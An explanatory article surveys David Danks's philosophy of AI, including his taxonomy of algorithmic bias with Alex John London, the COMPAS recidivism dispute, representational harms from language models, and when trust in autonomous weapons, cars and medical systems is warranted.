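# David Danks on Algorithmic Bias and Trust in Autonomous Systems

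## Who David Danks is and what "bias" means in this work

David Danks is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Virginia who works on machine learning and the ethics of artificial intelligence. He and the ethicist Alex John London wrote *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), a conference paper about what people mean when they call an algorithm biased. They define bias as deviation from a statistical, moral, legal or other standard, and they trace it to five sources. Danks has also written about when people have good reason to trust a machine that acts on its own, and he and London have proposed ways to regulate such machines.

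### The two authors

Danks studied philosophy at Princeton, where he graduated in 1996, and at UC San Diego, where he finished his doctorate in 2001, according to the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *David Danks*. Much of his research concerns how people learn what causes what, and how a computer could learn the same thing from data. According to UC San Diego's *David Danks*, he has developed several new algorithms for causal discovery, the task of working out from observations and experiments which variables influence which. His book *Unifying the Mind* (2014) presents one computational framework for many kinds of thinking. In the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA* (2025), Danks attributes his move from philosophy to AI to a curiosity about "the principles of any mind, whether human or machine".

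Danks was head of the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University when it gave him its L.L. Thurstone chair in philosophy and psychology (Rea, *David Danks Named L.L. Thurstone Professor of Philosophy and Psychology*, 2016). He wrote the bias paper there the following year. He moved to UC San Diego in 2021 (Danks, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2024) and to the University of Virginia in January 2026, with tenured appointments in philosophy and data science (Leiter Reports, *Danks from UC San Diego to Virginia*). He was also one of the first members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president.

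London is an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon, where he holds a chair in ethics and computational technologies and directs the Center for Ethics and Policy, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Alex John London*. He worked on medicine and biotechnology before turning to algorithms, and his book *For the Common Good* is about the ethics of research.

### Autonomous systems and the missing supervisor

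Danks and London use "autonomous system" to mean a machine that can adapt and act in new and often ill-defined conditions without a person directing each step. Their usual example is a self-driving car. They focus on the algorithms that let such a machine learn, recognise its situation and adjust to it, whether those algorithms run during training or in use.

People often turn to autonomous systems to avoid human failings. A self-driving car, for example, cannot fall asleep at the wheel or be distracted by background music. It seems natural to want these systems to be free of human prejudice too, and so to want the least biased algorithm available. Danks and London think this wish is reasonable up to a point, but they see two problems with it. First, "unbiased" has no single meaning. Second, an autonomous system may have no human making or monitoring its decisions who could notice a bias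 and compensate for it, so significant harm can continue for a long time before anyone sees it.

Adding a supervisor would not always help. As systems grow more complicated, their users find it harder to tell how a decision was made, and Danks and London point out that this matters more on some views of bias than on others. If bias lies wholly in outcomes, an auditor can check for it by counting outcomes, without knowing how the system works. But if bias can also lie in how a decision is made, a supervisor who sees only the outcomes can miss it. For example, a lending system might approve men and women at the same rate and still have turned down particular applicants because of their sex.

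### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London use "bias" in an older and more neutral sense, in which it "simply refers to deviation from a standard". In everyday English, the word is an accusation. An estimate has a statistical bias if it departs from a statistical standard, such as the true value in the population. A judgment has a moral bias if it departs from a moral norm, and a legal bias if it departs from what the law requires. They also mention social and psychological bias, and leave the list open.

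A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A lender's model that used a legally protected trait might forecast defaults very well, and so be statistically unbiased but legally biased. The reverse can happen when a developer leaves the trait out to comply with the law and the forecasts get worse.

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, later tightened the definition slightly to "systematic deviation" in an algorithm's output, performance or impact. The word "systematic" helps distinguish bias from the ordinary errors that every forecast makes, which fall in no particular direction. Their running example is a model that a university uses to predict which students will succeed. Its predictions are statistically biased if they depart systematically from the pattern in past records, and morally biased if, say, they depend in an illegitimate way on a student's gender.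 They add that the code alone does not determine whether a model is biased, since the same model could be unbiased at one university and biased at another because the students and purposes differ.

Fazelpour and Danks reject the objection that an algorithm is only mathematics, so any bias belongs to the people who use it. They reply that developers almost always tune an algorithm to do well on some measure of success, and that choosing the measure is already a judgment about what matters. A university could define student success by grades, later salary or the respect of fellow students, and each definition could favour different people. In politics, people with different priorities can sometimes support the same policy, but in training a model, different priorities almost always call for different targets, and so for different algorithms.

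Danks and London illustrate the neutral definition with two occupations. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions differ sharply from the overall population, so both show a statistical bias relative to it. Neither percentage is enough to establish a moral wrong. That also requires a moral standard for how jobs should be distributed or what should influence a person's prospects, as well as facts about how the imbalance arose.

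They do not conclude that the two imbalances are equally innocent. In a footnote they observe that these professions have a history of workplace discrimination against women and no such history against men, so a shortage of women is better evidence of discrimination than a shortage of men. It is still only evidence. Something morally objectionable might be keeping men out of speech pathology, and unequal numbers alone cannot rule that in or out. More recent counts leave the example standing: Data USA's *Aerospace engineers* puts women at 14.1% of that workforce in 2024, and Data USA's *Speechlanguage pathologists* has them at 95.4% of the other. (These come from a different data series, so the distance from 7.8% to 14.1% is not a clean measure of change.)

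Given this definition, Danks and London call the "bare accusation" that an algorithm is biased uninformative, since it leaves out which norm the algorithm departs from, by how much, and whether the departure is objectionable all things considered. The drawback of the neutral definition is that showing an algorithm is biased is not enough to condemn it, and a critic also has to name a standard and defend it.

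### The dispute over recidivism scores

Much of the academic debate about fair algorithms began with COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe. It scores a criminal defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10, and officials in many US states and localities have used it to help decide on bail, sentences and parole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, COMPAS works from a questionnaire and does not base its predictions on race. But in May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants.

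ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters reached their findings. They obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records. They defined a reoffender as someone arrested for a new offence within two years, excluding matters such as traffic tickets and missed court dates. They counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and scores above 4 as higher risk because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. They had two years of records for 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 white. Their counts yield the following rates.

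| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants as higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. The opposite error favoured white defendants, because those who reoffended were much more likely than black reoffenders to have received a low score.

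Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups, and the last row of the table roughly supports this. A higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, or if anything slightly more risk for a black defendant. Northpointe said the uneven errors were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are spread differently. ProPublica agreed that more black defendants should be expected in the higher-risk category, given their higher rate of rearrest, but called this "not the whole story". It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

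*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica put its two-year data set together, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the first and last rows of the table but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The two sides grouped the same people differently. Northpointe took everyone rated higher-risk and asked how many went on to reoffend, which is what a judge looking at a defendant's score wants to know. ProPublica took everyone who did not reoffend and asked how many had still been rated higher-risk, which matters to a defendant who is not going to reoffend.

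Arithmetic shows why the answers differ. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in the first group and 400 in the second go on to reoffend. In both groups, a test identifies 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it rates as higher risk do reoffend. In the first group, it identifies 300 reoffenders and rates 500 people as higher risk, so 200 of those ratings are wrong. Those 200 people are 40% of the 500 who did not reoffend. In the second group, it identifies 240 reoffenders and rates 400 people as higher risk, so 160 ratings are wrong. Those 160 people are 27% of the 600 who did not reoffend. The test scores the same for both groups on the first two measures, but people who do not reoffend are much more likely to be rated as higher risk if they are in the first group.

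Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can mean the same thing in both groups and also err equally in both only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the prediction is perfect. A version of this limit holds even when the two conditions are only approximately met. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that better prediction still reduces the total unavoidable unfairness for scores that are accurate on average across the whole population. The conflict is older than COMPAS. As Smola and Smola (2026) recall in *The Pokémon Theorem*, researchers found incompatible definitions of fairness in educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

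Danks and London mention the recidivism case only briefly, without working through the numbers. They note that the tool is not really an autonomous system, since it predicts and leaves the decision to others. But the case fits their definition very well. COMPAS was biased by the standard of equal error rates, close to unbiased by the standard of equal predictive value, and unbiased by the standard that race must not be an input. It did not meet the standard that equal shares of each group should get a higher-risk rating, since the table shows shares of 59% and 35%.

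All of these can be checked by counting or by looking at the inputs. The principle that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle which of them matters morally, because the like cases could be two people with the same score or two people who will behave the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Philosophers have defended both views. Hedden argues that a score must carry the same evidential weight in each group, which favours Northpointe's measure. Babic and Johnson King ask whether the people behind a score care equally about each group, and treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that they do not. On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants.

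Danks and London take no position on which measure should prevail. They object that public discussion had conflated statistical, ethical and legal biases, which enter such a tool "in different places and in different ways". They see little reason to expect one remedy to work for all of them.

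## Five sources of algorithmic bias and what to do about each

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London list five places where bias can enter a system: the training data, the choice of which information to use, the computation itself, the setting in which people use the system, and the way a person or another machine interprets its output. They expect remedies to differ depending on where the bias enters.

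### How bias enters a system

Training data bias arises when the data do not fit the intended use. Suppose a company wants to sell a self-driving car throughout the United States but collects all its data in Pittsburgh. Even with a neutral learning algorithm, the car will learn the customs of Pittsburgh drivers and may do badly elsewhere. The same car might have no statistical bias when judged against Pittsburgh traffic alone. Danks and London add that this bias is easy to miss, because developers often keep their data private and users see only the finished model.

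A developer might also bias the data on purpose. Danks and London imagine an algorithm for allocating healthcare, whose decisions will shape the future population. If present conditions are unjust, training on accurate records may help preserve them. The developer could instead train on data that reflect the distribution society ought to have, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

Algorithmic focus bias comes from the choice of which available information an algorithm uses. The main example involves a variable that the law forbids for a certain kind of decision, like the protected trait in the lender's model. If the variable carries useful information, the developer has to accept either a legal bias or a statistical one.

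Algorithmic processing bias comes from the computation itself. The simplest example is a statistically biased estimator, a formula whose results miss the true value even when averaged over many samples. Developers often choose one deliberately because an unbiased estimator's results can vary widely between small samples.

An invented example shows how accepting some bias can reduce error. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 1, and an unbiased estimator of it has a variance of 4. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so here it is 4. Halving every estimate lowers the average estimate to 0.5, a bias of −0.5, which adds 0.25 to the error. It also divides the variance by four, to 1, so the mean squared error falls to 1.25. This works only because the true value is small. If it were 10, the bias would be −5 and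 the error would rise to 26.

Danks and London think that many, and perhaps most, processing biases are deliberate. For example, many learning algorithms have settings that stop a model from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely. A more dramatic example is an "ethical governor", a module that prevents an autonomous weapon from firing at suspected enemy combatants near a UNESCO-protected site. The weapon then departs from what a neutral algorithm would have done in order to comply with a moral norm.

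Transfer context bias arises when people use a system outside the setting it was made for. A car built for American roads would perform badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. A less obvious case is a healthcare system built for a research hospital and then used in a rural clinic. The clinic probably differs from the hospital in many ways that affect the system's accuracy. If the system was also designed around the hospital's resources, it may allocate the clinic's care in ways that are morally wrong.

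In Britain, as outside Pittsburgh, the car meets roads that its data did not cover. Danks and London distinguish the two cases by intended use. If the developers had meant the car for the whole world, its failure in Britain would count as training data bias. The difference affects who should act. A developer with the wrong data should collect more, while a user who has taken a car to the wrong country should stop driving it there. But Danks and London observe that developers often leave the intended setting unstated, which can make the right diagnosis unclear. A company could even shift the blame to its customers by narrowing its description of the intended use after something went wrong.

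Interpretation bias, which can occur within an algorithm's intended setting, is a mismatch between the information the algorithm produces and the information its user needs. Danks and London describe a surveillance system that directs its resources according to each person's "surveillance value". That value could measure how uncertain the system is about who someone is, how likely the person is to be doing something worth watching, or how closely the person resembles known wrongdoers in a database. A controller that confuses the first with the second will pursue people who are merely hard to identify.

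People make a similar mistake when they treat a predictor as a cause. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a university where taking advanced classes predicts success. The prediction may be accurate, but moving every student in remedial courses into advanced ones would be a mistake.

### Choosing a response

Danks and London argue that developers should decide whether a bias is objectionable, all things considered, before trying to remove it. To do this, developers need to understand what the system will do in its social setting and which ethical and legal norms apply there. For example, if a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash, some people think it should minimise deaths, whoever dies, while others think it may give extra weight to its passengers. Whichever rule the developers choose, some people will consider it morally biased.

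Danks and London then suppose that people would trust self-driving cars only if the cars favoured their passengers. In that case, if the cars would greatly reduce road deaths, there might be an ethical obligation to accept the bias. The argument needs evidence that people would reject an impartial car, but Danks and London only suppose that they would.

If a bias is objectionable, the best outcome is to redesign the algorithm without it. Another option is to narrow the system's use. The maker of the Pittsburgh car could keep it in Pittsburgh until there were data from other places. A third is to add a compensating bias, which is an opposite bias elsewhere in the system that offsets the first.

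Reweighting a sample is a simple illustration, again with invented numbers. Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and a disease affects 10% of the first and 30% of the second, so the overall rate is 20%. A researcher samples 800 people from the first group and 200 from the second. The sample contains 80 cases from the first group and 60 from the second, which gives an estimate of 14%. To correct this, the researcher weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the first group and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second. The 80 cases now count as 50 and the 60 cases as 150, which makes 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

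The calculation gives each person in the smaller sample four times as much weight as each person in the larger one, and this unequal treatment cancels the unequal sampling. It works because the researcher knows the true size of each group. Danks and London likewise say that compensating for a bias requires knowing its nature. Reweighting would not correct records that misstated who was ill. It also could not help the Pittsburgh car, because weighting cannot add places that are missing from the data.

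The person or machine that receives an algorithm's output can also compensate for bias. If the algorithm relies on information it shouldn't use, and nobody can fix it, the recipient can decline to act on the output alone. This correction is rougher than reweighting, because the recipient may not know how much to discount the output.

Sometimes no response satisfies every standard, so the only choice is between algorithms with different biases. This happens when a sensitive variable carries information relevant to the task. Danks and London say "unbiased" then loses its clear meaning, because it suggests a goal that nobody can reach.

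### Gender as a proxy

Gender normally has no moral relevance to how well someone does a job, so an algorithm that used it would have a focus bias. The hardest case in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* is whether an employer may use gender as a proxy for a trait that correlates with it, when that trait bears on job performance, is hard to measure, and would be unobjectionable to use directly.

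Danks and London see considerations on both sides and leave the question open. The algorithm would still be using gender, but only as a proxy for something acceptable, so it is less clear that it violates the moral standard. One reason to resist the proxy is that an applicant who has the useful trait, but belongs to the gender in which it is rarer, would still get a lower score.

Leaving gender out would not solve the problem either. Fazelpour and Danks point out that other variables often carry the same information, as home zip codes do for race in the United States. They conclude that simply hiding sensitive information from an algorithm almost never prevents bias. It can also disadvantage smaller groups, because algorithms often give special weight to whatever predicts outcomes for the majority. And many methods for correcting a bias require information about who belongs to which group,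 so a rule against using that information can hinder the correction.

### Earlier and later ways of sorting bias

In 1996, two decades before Danks and London, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds, as Stinson (2025) explains in *Fuck the Algorithm*. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers and usually predates the system. Technical bias comes from the system's construction, such as a small screen that hides some options. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for example when it gives written instructions to people who cannot read. All three are kinds of unfair discrimination, whereas Danks and London's five sources can also produce harmless or useful deviations.

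Stinson finds the earlier scheme too coarse and tests it on Street Bump, a phone app that detects bumps in the road during drives and reports them to a system that allocates repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthier neighbourhoods, so the app missed bumps in poorer ones. Under the earlier scheme, this bias could be preexisting, since the inequality was already there; technical, since the app needed certain phones; or emergent, since the designers misjudged their users. Danks and London's scheme handles the case more easily. It places the problem in the data, which came disproportionately from part of the city, when the app was supposed to make repairs fairer across all of it.

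Their scheme also usefully divides emergent bias into two problems: using a system in the wrong setting, which requires the user to stop using it or adapt it, and misreading its output, which requires a better explanation of what the output means.

In later work, Fazelpour and Danks instead organize the sources of bias by stages in an algorithm's development: problem specification, data, modelling and validation, and deployment. Problem specification, the choice of what to predict, has no obvious place among the original five sources. Suppose a university defines success as good grades in the first year, when minority students face extra difficulties. Using predictions of first-year grades to decide on admission or financial aid could harm these students more than using predictions of second-year grades. The choice of target would put them at a disadvantage even if the data were accurate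 and the computation sound.

They also separate two problems previously grouped together as "training data bias". In one, the data accurately record an unjust situation, such as racism at a university that makes some students less likely to succeed. In the other, the data are collected poorly, as when a university surveys students' needs only at its counselling service and misses those who never go there. Better sampling would solve the second problem but not the first. The university also has no grades for the applicants it rejected, so it cannot tell from its records how they would have done.

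The revised account focuses more on what happens after deployment, when a model that was unbiased at launch can become biased as people respond to it. This year's decisions about student support affect which students succeed next year, which in turn affects the data for the next model. If the university helps only students below a certain grade average, some may let their grades fall to qualify.

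Fazelpour and Danks are cautious about technical repairs. The usual method is to choose a mathematical measure of fairness and alter the data or the learning algorithm to reduce bias on that measure. They think it is often better to fix the underlying problem in the organisation or in society. They do not recommend abandoning algorithms, since even a biased one may be better than the human practice it replaces.

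### Objections to the five sources

Danks and London concede that some biases fit more than one category. They do not claim that the list is complete, but they believe it covers the vast majority of cases. Overlap does little harm when a developer is looking for everything that might be wrong, but it matters more when the category determines who has to fix the problem, as with the car in Britain.

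Danks and London accept that transfer context bias, which comes from misusing an algorithm, is in a sense the user's bias. They include it because many cases that people call algorithmic bias are of this kind. They don't treat interpretation bias as merely user error, because developers can rarely specify exactly what an output means in every context.

Stinson's more general answer is to separate where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and took too long to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Alphabetical order is harmless at a conference registration desk, but here it determined which pupils went without a teacher. One can locate the bias in using alphabetical order to assign classes without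 deciding whether the school boards were negligent.

The Toronto case is also a counterexample to the popular view that bias comes only from data. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, took that position in 2020 after an image tool turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. In Toronto the data were the pupils' names, which contained no error to correct.

The most serious objection is that the taxonomy does not establish which standard should take priority. Danks and London reply that this is a question about values, which technology cannot settle alone. That is a fair defence of a list of sources, but a less satisfying one of the response procedure. The procedure begins with deciding whether a bias is objectionable and may end with deciding which standard to give up, and it offers little help with either decision to people who disagree about values.

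A standard can be unfair even when it is applied evenly. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) cite Franke's distinction between applying a standard unevenly and selecting a biased one. They also discuss rules that require people to use their real names online. Even if a website enforced such a rule evenly, people could still dispute what counts as a real name and who decides. A critic who calls the rule itself biased needs a second standard to judge it by.

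Danks and London ask people to at least name their standard, but many still don't. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and language models and found that 82% gave no working definition of bias, according to Murray-Rust and colleagues.

### Language models without a single purpose

Large language models are hard to fit into a taxonomy that depends on intended use, because the same model may help one person edit an email and another assess job applicants. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no such model can be fair in every context. A lender may need to exclude information about gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether the patient is pregnant. Removing every sensitive attribute would leave the model with too little information to be useful, and current methods cannot reliably remove an association for one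 task alone.

This is a conceptual argument, and Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that a new technical framework might overcome it. In practice, they recommend evaluating models in particular contexts, which fits Danks and London's approach. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general model has an intended use and a population in mind, so it can check the tool for all five sources of bias.

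Anthis and colleagues also warn that a system made of fair models may be unfair, for example when one model feeds its output to another. Compensating bias is the opposite case, in which biased components make an unbiased system. Either way, someone has to test the whole system.

Murray-Rust and colleagues go further and argue that "bias" is often the wrong word for what language models do. When someone uses a model for open-ended writing, there may be no decision to audit and no agreed standard. They prefer to ask what position a model's text expresses and how it came to express that position. They look for answers in the text collection, the later training, the developer's standing instructions, the application and the conversation. At each layer, they distinguish the people involved, the behaviour those people intended and the behaviour that resulted.

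Some of their own examples still fit the older vocabulary. The makers of C4, a large text collection, tried to filter out harmful content, but the filter also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. That result deviates from what they intended, and Danks and London would call it training data bias. The case for a new vocabulary is stronger for a poem or a political essay, where readers may want a distinctive point of view and have no neutral version to compare it with.

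### Harms to how people think

Danks's later work with Jennifer Chien examines the effects of bias on people rather than its sources. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) separates allocative harms, such as losing a job or a loan, from representational harms, which concern how people see themselves and others. Earlier definitions of representational harms relied mostly on observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. Chien and Danks also include changes in people's thoughts and feelings that may harm them. For example, an algorithm might approve someone's loan but mark them as a credit risk, which may lower their opinion of themselves.

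Chien and Danks's main case is a conversation in which ChatGPT, asked for famous soccer stars, listed only men. They suggest that such an answer could make a woman less likely to pursue the sport, or lead a user to see soccer as more masculine, but they did not measure the conversation's effect on users. They propose adapting existing psychological questionnaires to measure such effects, but acknowledge that this could take years of follow-up and that it would be hard to trace a change in someone's outlook to a particular chat.

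Chien and Danks think language models are especially prone to these harms because they tend to give the most common answer, in fluent prose and often without sources. As the models spread, people see the same answers repeatedly and may come to accept them as true. Removing or rebalancing the content does not solve this. Putting a female criminal in a story does not undo the association between men and crime, and even flattering stereotypes can cause stress. Deleting an accurate association can also do harm, for instance if people then receive loans without the support they need. Chien and Danks would rather have systems show several possible answers, or include stories told from the perspective of excluded groups, to give users a reason to stop and think.

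Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, classify what a system does, such as stereotyping or demeaning a group, while they read Chien and Danks as classifying the effects on people. This distinction helps in testing these ideas, because a developer can look for stereotypes in a model's output but has to study the people who read them to find out whether they changed anyone's mind.

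## When trust in an autonomous system is warranted

Danks and London's argument for a self-driving car that favours its passengers depended on what people would be willing to trust. Being willing to trust a machine is different from having good reason to. Someone might refuse to ride in a car that drives more safely than they do, or trust one that cannot handle snow. In his work on trust, Danks asks what could give a person good reason to depend on a machine that makes its own decisions.

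### Thin and thick trust

LaRosa and Danks (2018), in *Impacts on Trust of Healthcare AI*, describe trust as making oneself vulnerable because of what one expects from someone or something else. Thin trust rests on knowing what the other will do. A driver trusts a car to start in the morning because it has started on other mornings, and need not know how the ignition works. Thick trust rests on knowing why the other acts. People trust a close friend because they understand the friend's beliefs, values and intentions, even if the friend sometimes surprises them. (Danks's papers use several names for this pair, including "behavioral" and "understanding" trust.)

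The difference matters most when conditions change. A record of past behaviour supports predictions only about similar conditions, so thin trust gives no guidance in a new situation. Someone who knows why a friend acts can work out what the friend would probably do in circumstances neither has met. A system with years of good results at a research hospital may deserve thin trust there, but those results are weak evidence of how it will perform at a rural clinic, where transfer context bias may appear.

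People often trust strangers because of their jobs. LaRosa and Danks do not treat this as a separate kind of trust, since a job can support either of the other two. A rubbish collector's job is mostly routine, so residents can expect an empty bin on Wednesday without knowing anything about the collector's values. A doctor's job involves skills, knowledge and a commitment to patients' health, so a patient has some reason for thick trust at the first appointment.

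### Soldiers and autonomous weapons

*Trust but Verify* (Heather Roff and Danks, 2018) argues that soldiers currently have no way to develop the trust they would need in an autonomous weapon. The slides for their talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, limit the argument to weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator, respond to changes in context, and make plans that reach beyond an immediate goal. Roff and Danks thought such weapons would probably arrive in the near future.

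The argument begins with ordinary equipment, in which soldiers need only thin trust. A rifle has to fire when someone pulls the trigger, and the only explanation for why it fires is mechanical. Soldiers need thick trust in one another, because battlefields change quickly and they have to count on their comrades to act sensibly in situations that training could not cover. They can do so because people have reasons that other people understand.

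An autonomous weapon can do something new even in familiar conditions, and it adapts to unfamiliar ones, so soldiers cannot predict it well enough for thin trust. They cannot have thick trust in it either, because it has no human beliefs or desires and they are unlikely to know what guides it instead, especially if it keeps learning. Roff and Danks conclude that, paradoxically, more autonomy can mean less trust, at least for near-future weapons and under present training and doctrine.

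The claim about thin trust is the easiest to dispute, because a system's results can be predictable even when the details of its behavior are not. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that no human would have played. Nobody could have predicted the move, but a spectator could reasonably have predicted that the program would play well. Likewise, soldiers might not care which route a weapon takes through a building as long as it reliably avoids harming their own side.

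This reply works well for Go, where the rules and the definition of winning stay fixed. But a battlefield may differ from the places where engineers tested the weapon, and the enemy has strong reasons to make it differ. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of someone putting tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit sign. He expects an adversary to look hard for such tricks. Good average performance in testing is therefore only a partial basis for thin trust in war.

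Roff and Danks suggest three ways to build trust in an autonomous weapon. One is to give the weapon a specialist handler, like a military dog's. The handler would have the time and training to learn why the weapon acts as it does, and the rest of the unit could presumably trust the handler's judgment. Another is to train the weapon with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, so that every soldier has some experience with it. The third is to change how militaries develop and buy these weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. They add that soldiers may need all three.

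The change to development and acquisition seems the most important of these because the others depend on it. A dog handler can draw on what people already know about dogs, but a weapon's handler would need its designers to explain how it works. Joint training would show soldiers how the weapon behaves, which supports thin trust in conditions similar to the training. But it would not be enough to teach them why the weapon behaves that way if they interpreted its behaviour by imagining a human in its place.

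Danks also wants a person to examine the weapon and its surroundings before each mission and decide whether to deploy it. He prefers this to relying on an off switch during the mission, because the enemy would try to use the switch too. Whoever makes the decision still needs good reason to trust the weapon to behave acceptably after launch. Danks tells Increment that commanders have a strong motive to be careful, because they are likely to answer for the failures of weapons they deploy.

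*Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reports that US service members generally doubt the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power. Their trust depends on a machine's technical specifications, how effective they think it is, and regulatory oversight. Trust based on these factors is closer to thin trust backed by outside assurance than to trust based on knowledge of a machine's reasons. The findings show what makes soldiers willing to trust a machine, but not whether that trust would be warranted.

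### Cars, doctors and diagnostic systems

Danks (2017) describes the same problem with self-driving cars in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*. People value these cars because they can make flexible decisions in varied situations, but that flexibility makes them hard to predict. Danks writes that his wife trusts him to drive safely without knowing exactly what he will do, because she knows how he reasons when driving. People can easily infer one another's reasons because they think in roughly similar ways, but a passenger who tries to infer the reasons for a car's decisions may be badly wrong.

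For example, when a ball rolls into the road, most drivers slow down in case a child runs after it. Passengers might expect a self-driving car to do the same, but the car may detect only an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed. The passengers' mistake resembles interpretation bias, except that they misread the car's behaviour instead of an output. Watching the car for longer would not necessarily correct them, because they could keep explaining its behaviour in human terms until a similar situation arose. Danks considers building cars that reason more like people, so that passengers could understand them, but says this would require a massive change in how engineers design cars.

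In medicine, a machine can also affect how much people trust each other. LaRosa and Danks focus mainly on patients' trust in their doctors, which has to be thick because patients rarely know enough to predict what a doctor will do. They trace this trust to the doctor's licence, the social role of doctors, and the patient's own experience of the doctor. If a machine takes over a diagnosis, the licence no longer covers that part of the work, so the patient needs to know that someone has properly approved the machine. The social role may weaken if patients see doctors as mere users of software, or grow stronger if patients see them as experts in using it. The patient's experience will improve if the machine prevents misdiagnoses, and worsen if it raises many false alarms and the doctor defers to it.

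The same system can raise trust in some ways and lower it in others. LaRosa and Danks imagine software that monitors patients and passes information to the doctor. People are often more willing to admit embarrassing facts, such as not taking their medication, to a computer, so the doctor might learn more and choose a better treatment. But patients might also feel that the doctor had handed over the job of listening to them. Whether trust rises or falls overall is an empirical question that LaRosa and Danks do not try to answer.

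LaRosa and Danks propose three rules to protect patients' trust. An independent body should oversee the training of doctors who use AI. Patients should give "educated consent", which means discussing the technology and actively agreeing to it, whereas ordinary informed consent requires only that they receive the relevant information. Until a system becomes the accepted standard of care, doctors should offer a human alternative. LaRosa and Danks admit that educating patients would be a substantial burden because these systems can be hard to understand.

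The medical case also shows why knowing someone's reasons may not be enough for trust. A patient taking lithium for bipolar disorder may find weekly blood tests disruptive and want fewer, while the doctor insists on them to prevent a dangerous build-up of the drug. The patient can fully understand this reasoning and still trust the doctor less, because the doctor seems to care about the wrong things. In an extreme case, understanding a swindler's obvious motives gives the victim a reason to stay away.

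Danks later gave values a larger role in his account. In *Trust, AI, and (Societal) Values* (2021), he describes the truster's values as critical to trust in AI and asks what it would take for a whole medical community to trust a diagnostic system. A single doctor can compare the system's priorities with their own, but a profession may first have to settle disagreements among its members, for instance over how many false alarms are worth one extra tumour found early.

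There may also be no single kind of trustworthiness for engineers to build in. In the abstract of his talk "The Value of Trustworthy AI", included in the AI and ethics conference programme *Invited talks* (AIES, 2019), Danks argues that the appropriate kind depends on a person's goals and on how the person interacts with the system. For example, a radiologist who uses a program on one type of scan and checks every result might need only thin trust. A patient who follows a program's advice at home, with nobody checking it, would need more. Danks thinks the appropriate kind of trustworthiness is arguably the main thing people should want from AI.

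### Whether machines can be trusted or only relied on

Some philosophers think this discussion misuses the word "trust". Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) objects to a European Commission expert group's view that AI technology itself can be trustworthy. It compares three accounts of trust. All three require the truster to have confidence in the other party, to believe it is competent, and to be vulnerable to what it does. The rational account requires only this and treats trust as a prediction. The affective account adds that the other party acts from goodwill towards the truster, and the normative account adds that it acts from a commitment to do what it ought to do. On these last two accounts, the truster may feel betrayed if the other party fails.

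Ryan accepts that AI can satisfy the rational account, but says this account describes reliance, not trust. AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, so it satisfies neither of the other accounts. He thinks that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to see it as human and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it.

Thin trust is what Ryan calls reliance. Danks could use Ryan's term without changing his argument, since his claim about autonomous weapons, that soldiers cannot rely on equipment they cannot predict, would still hold.

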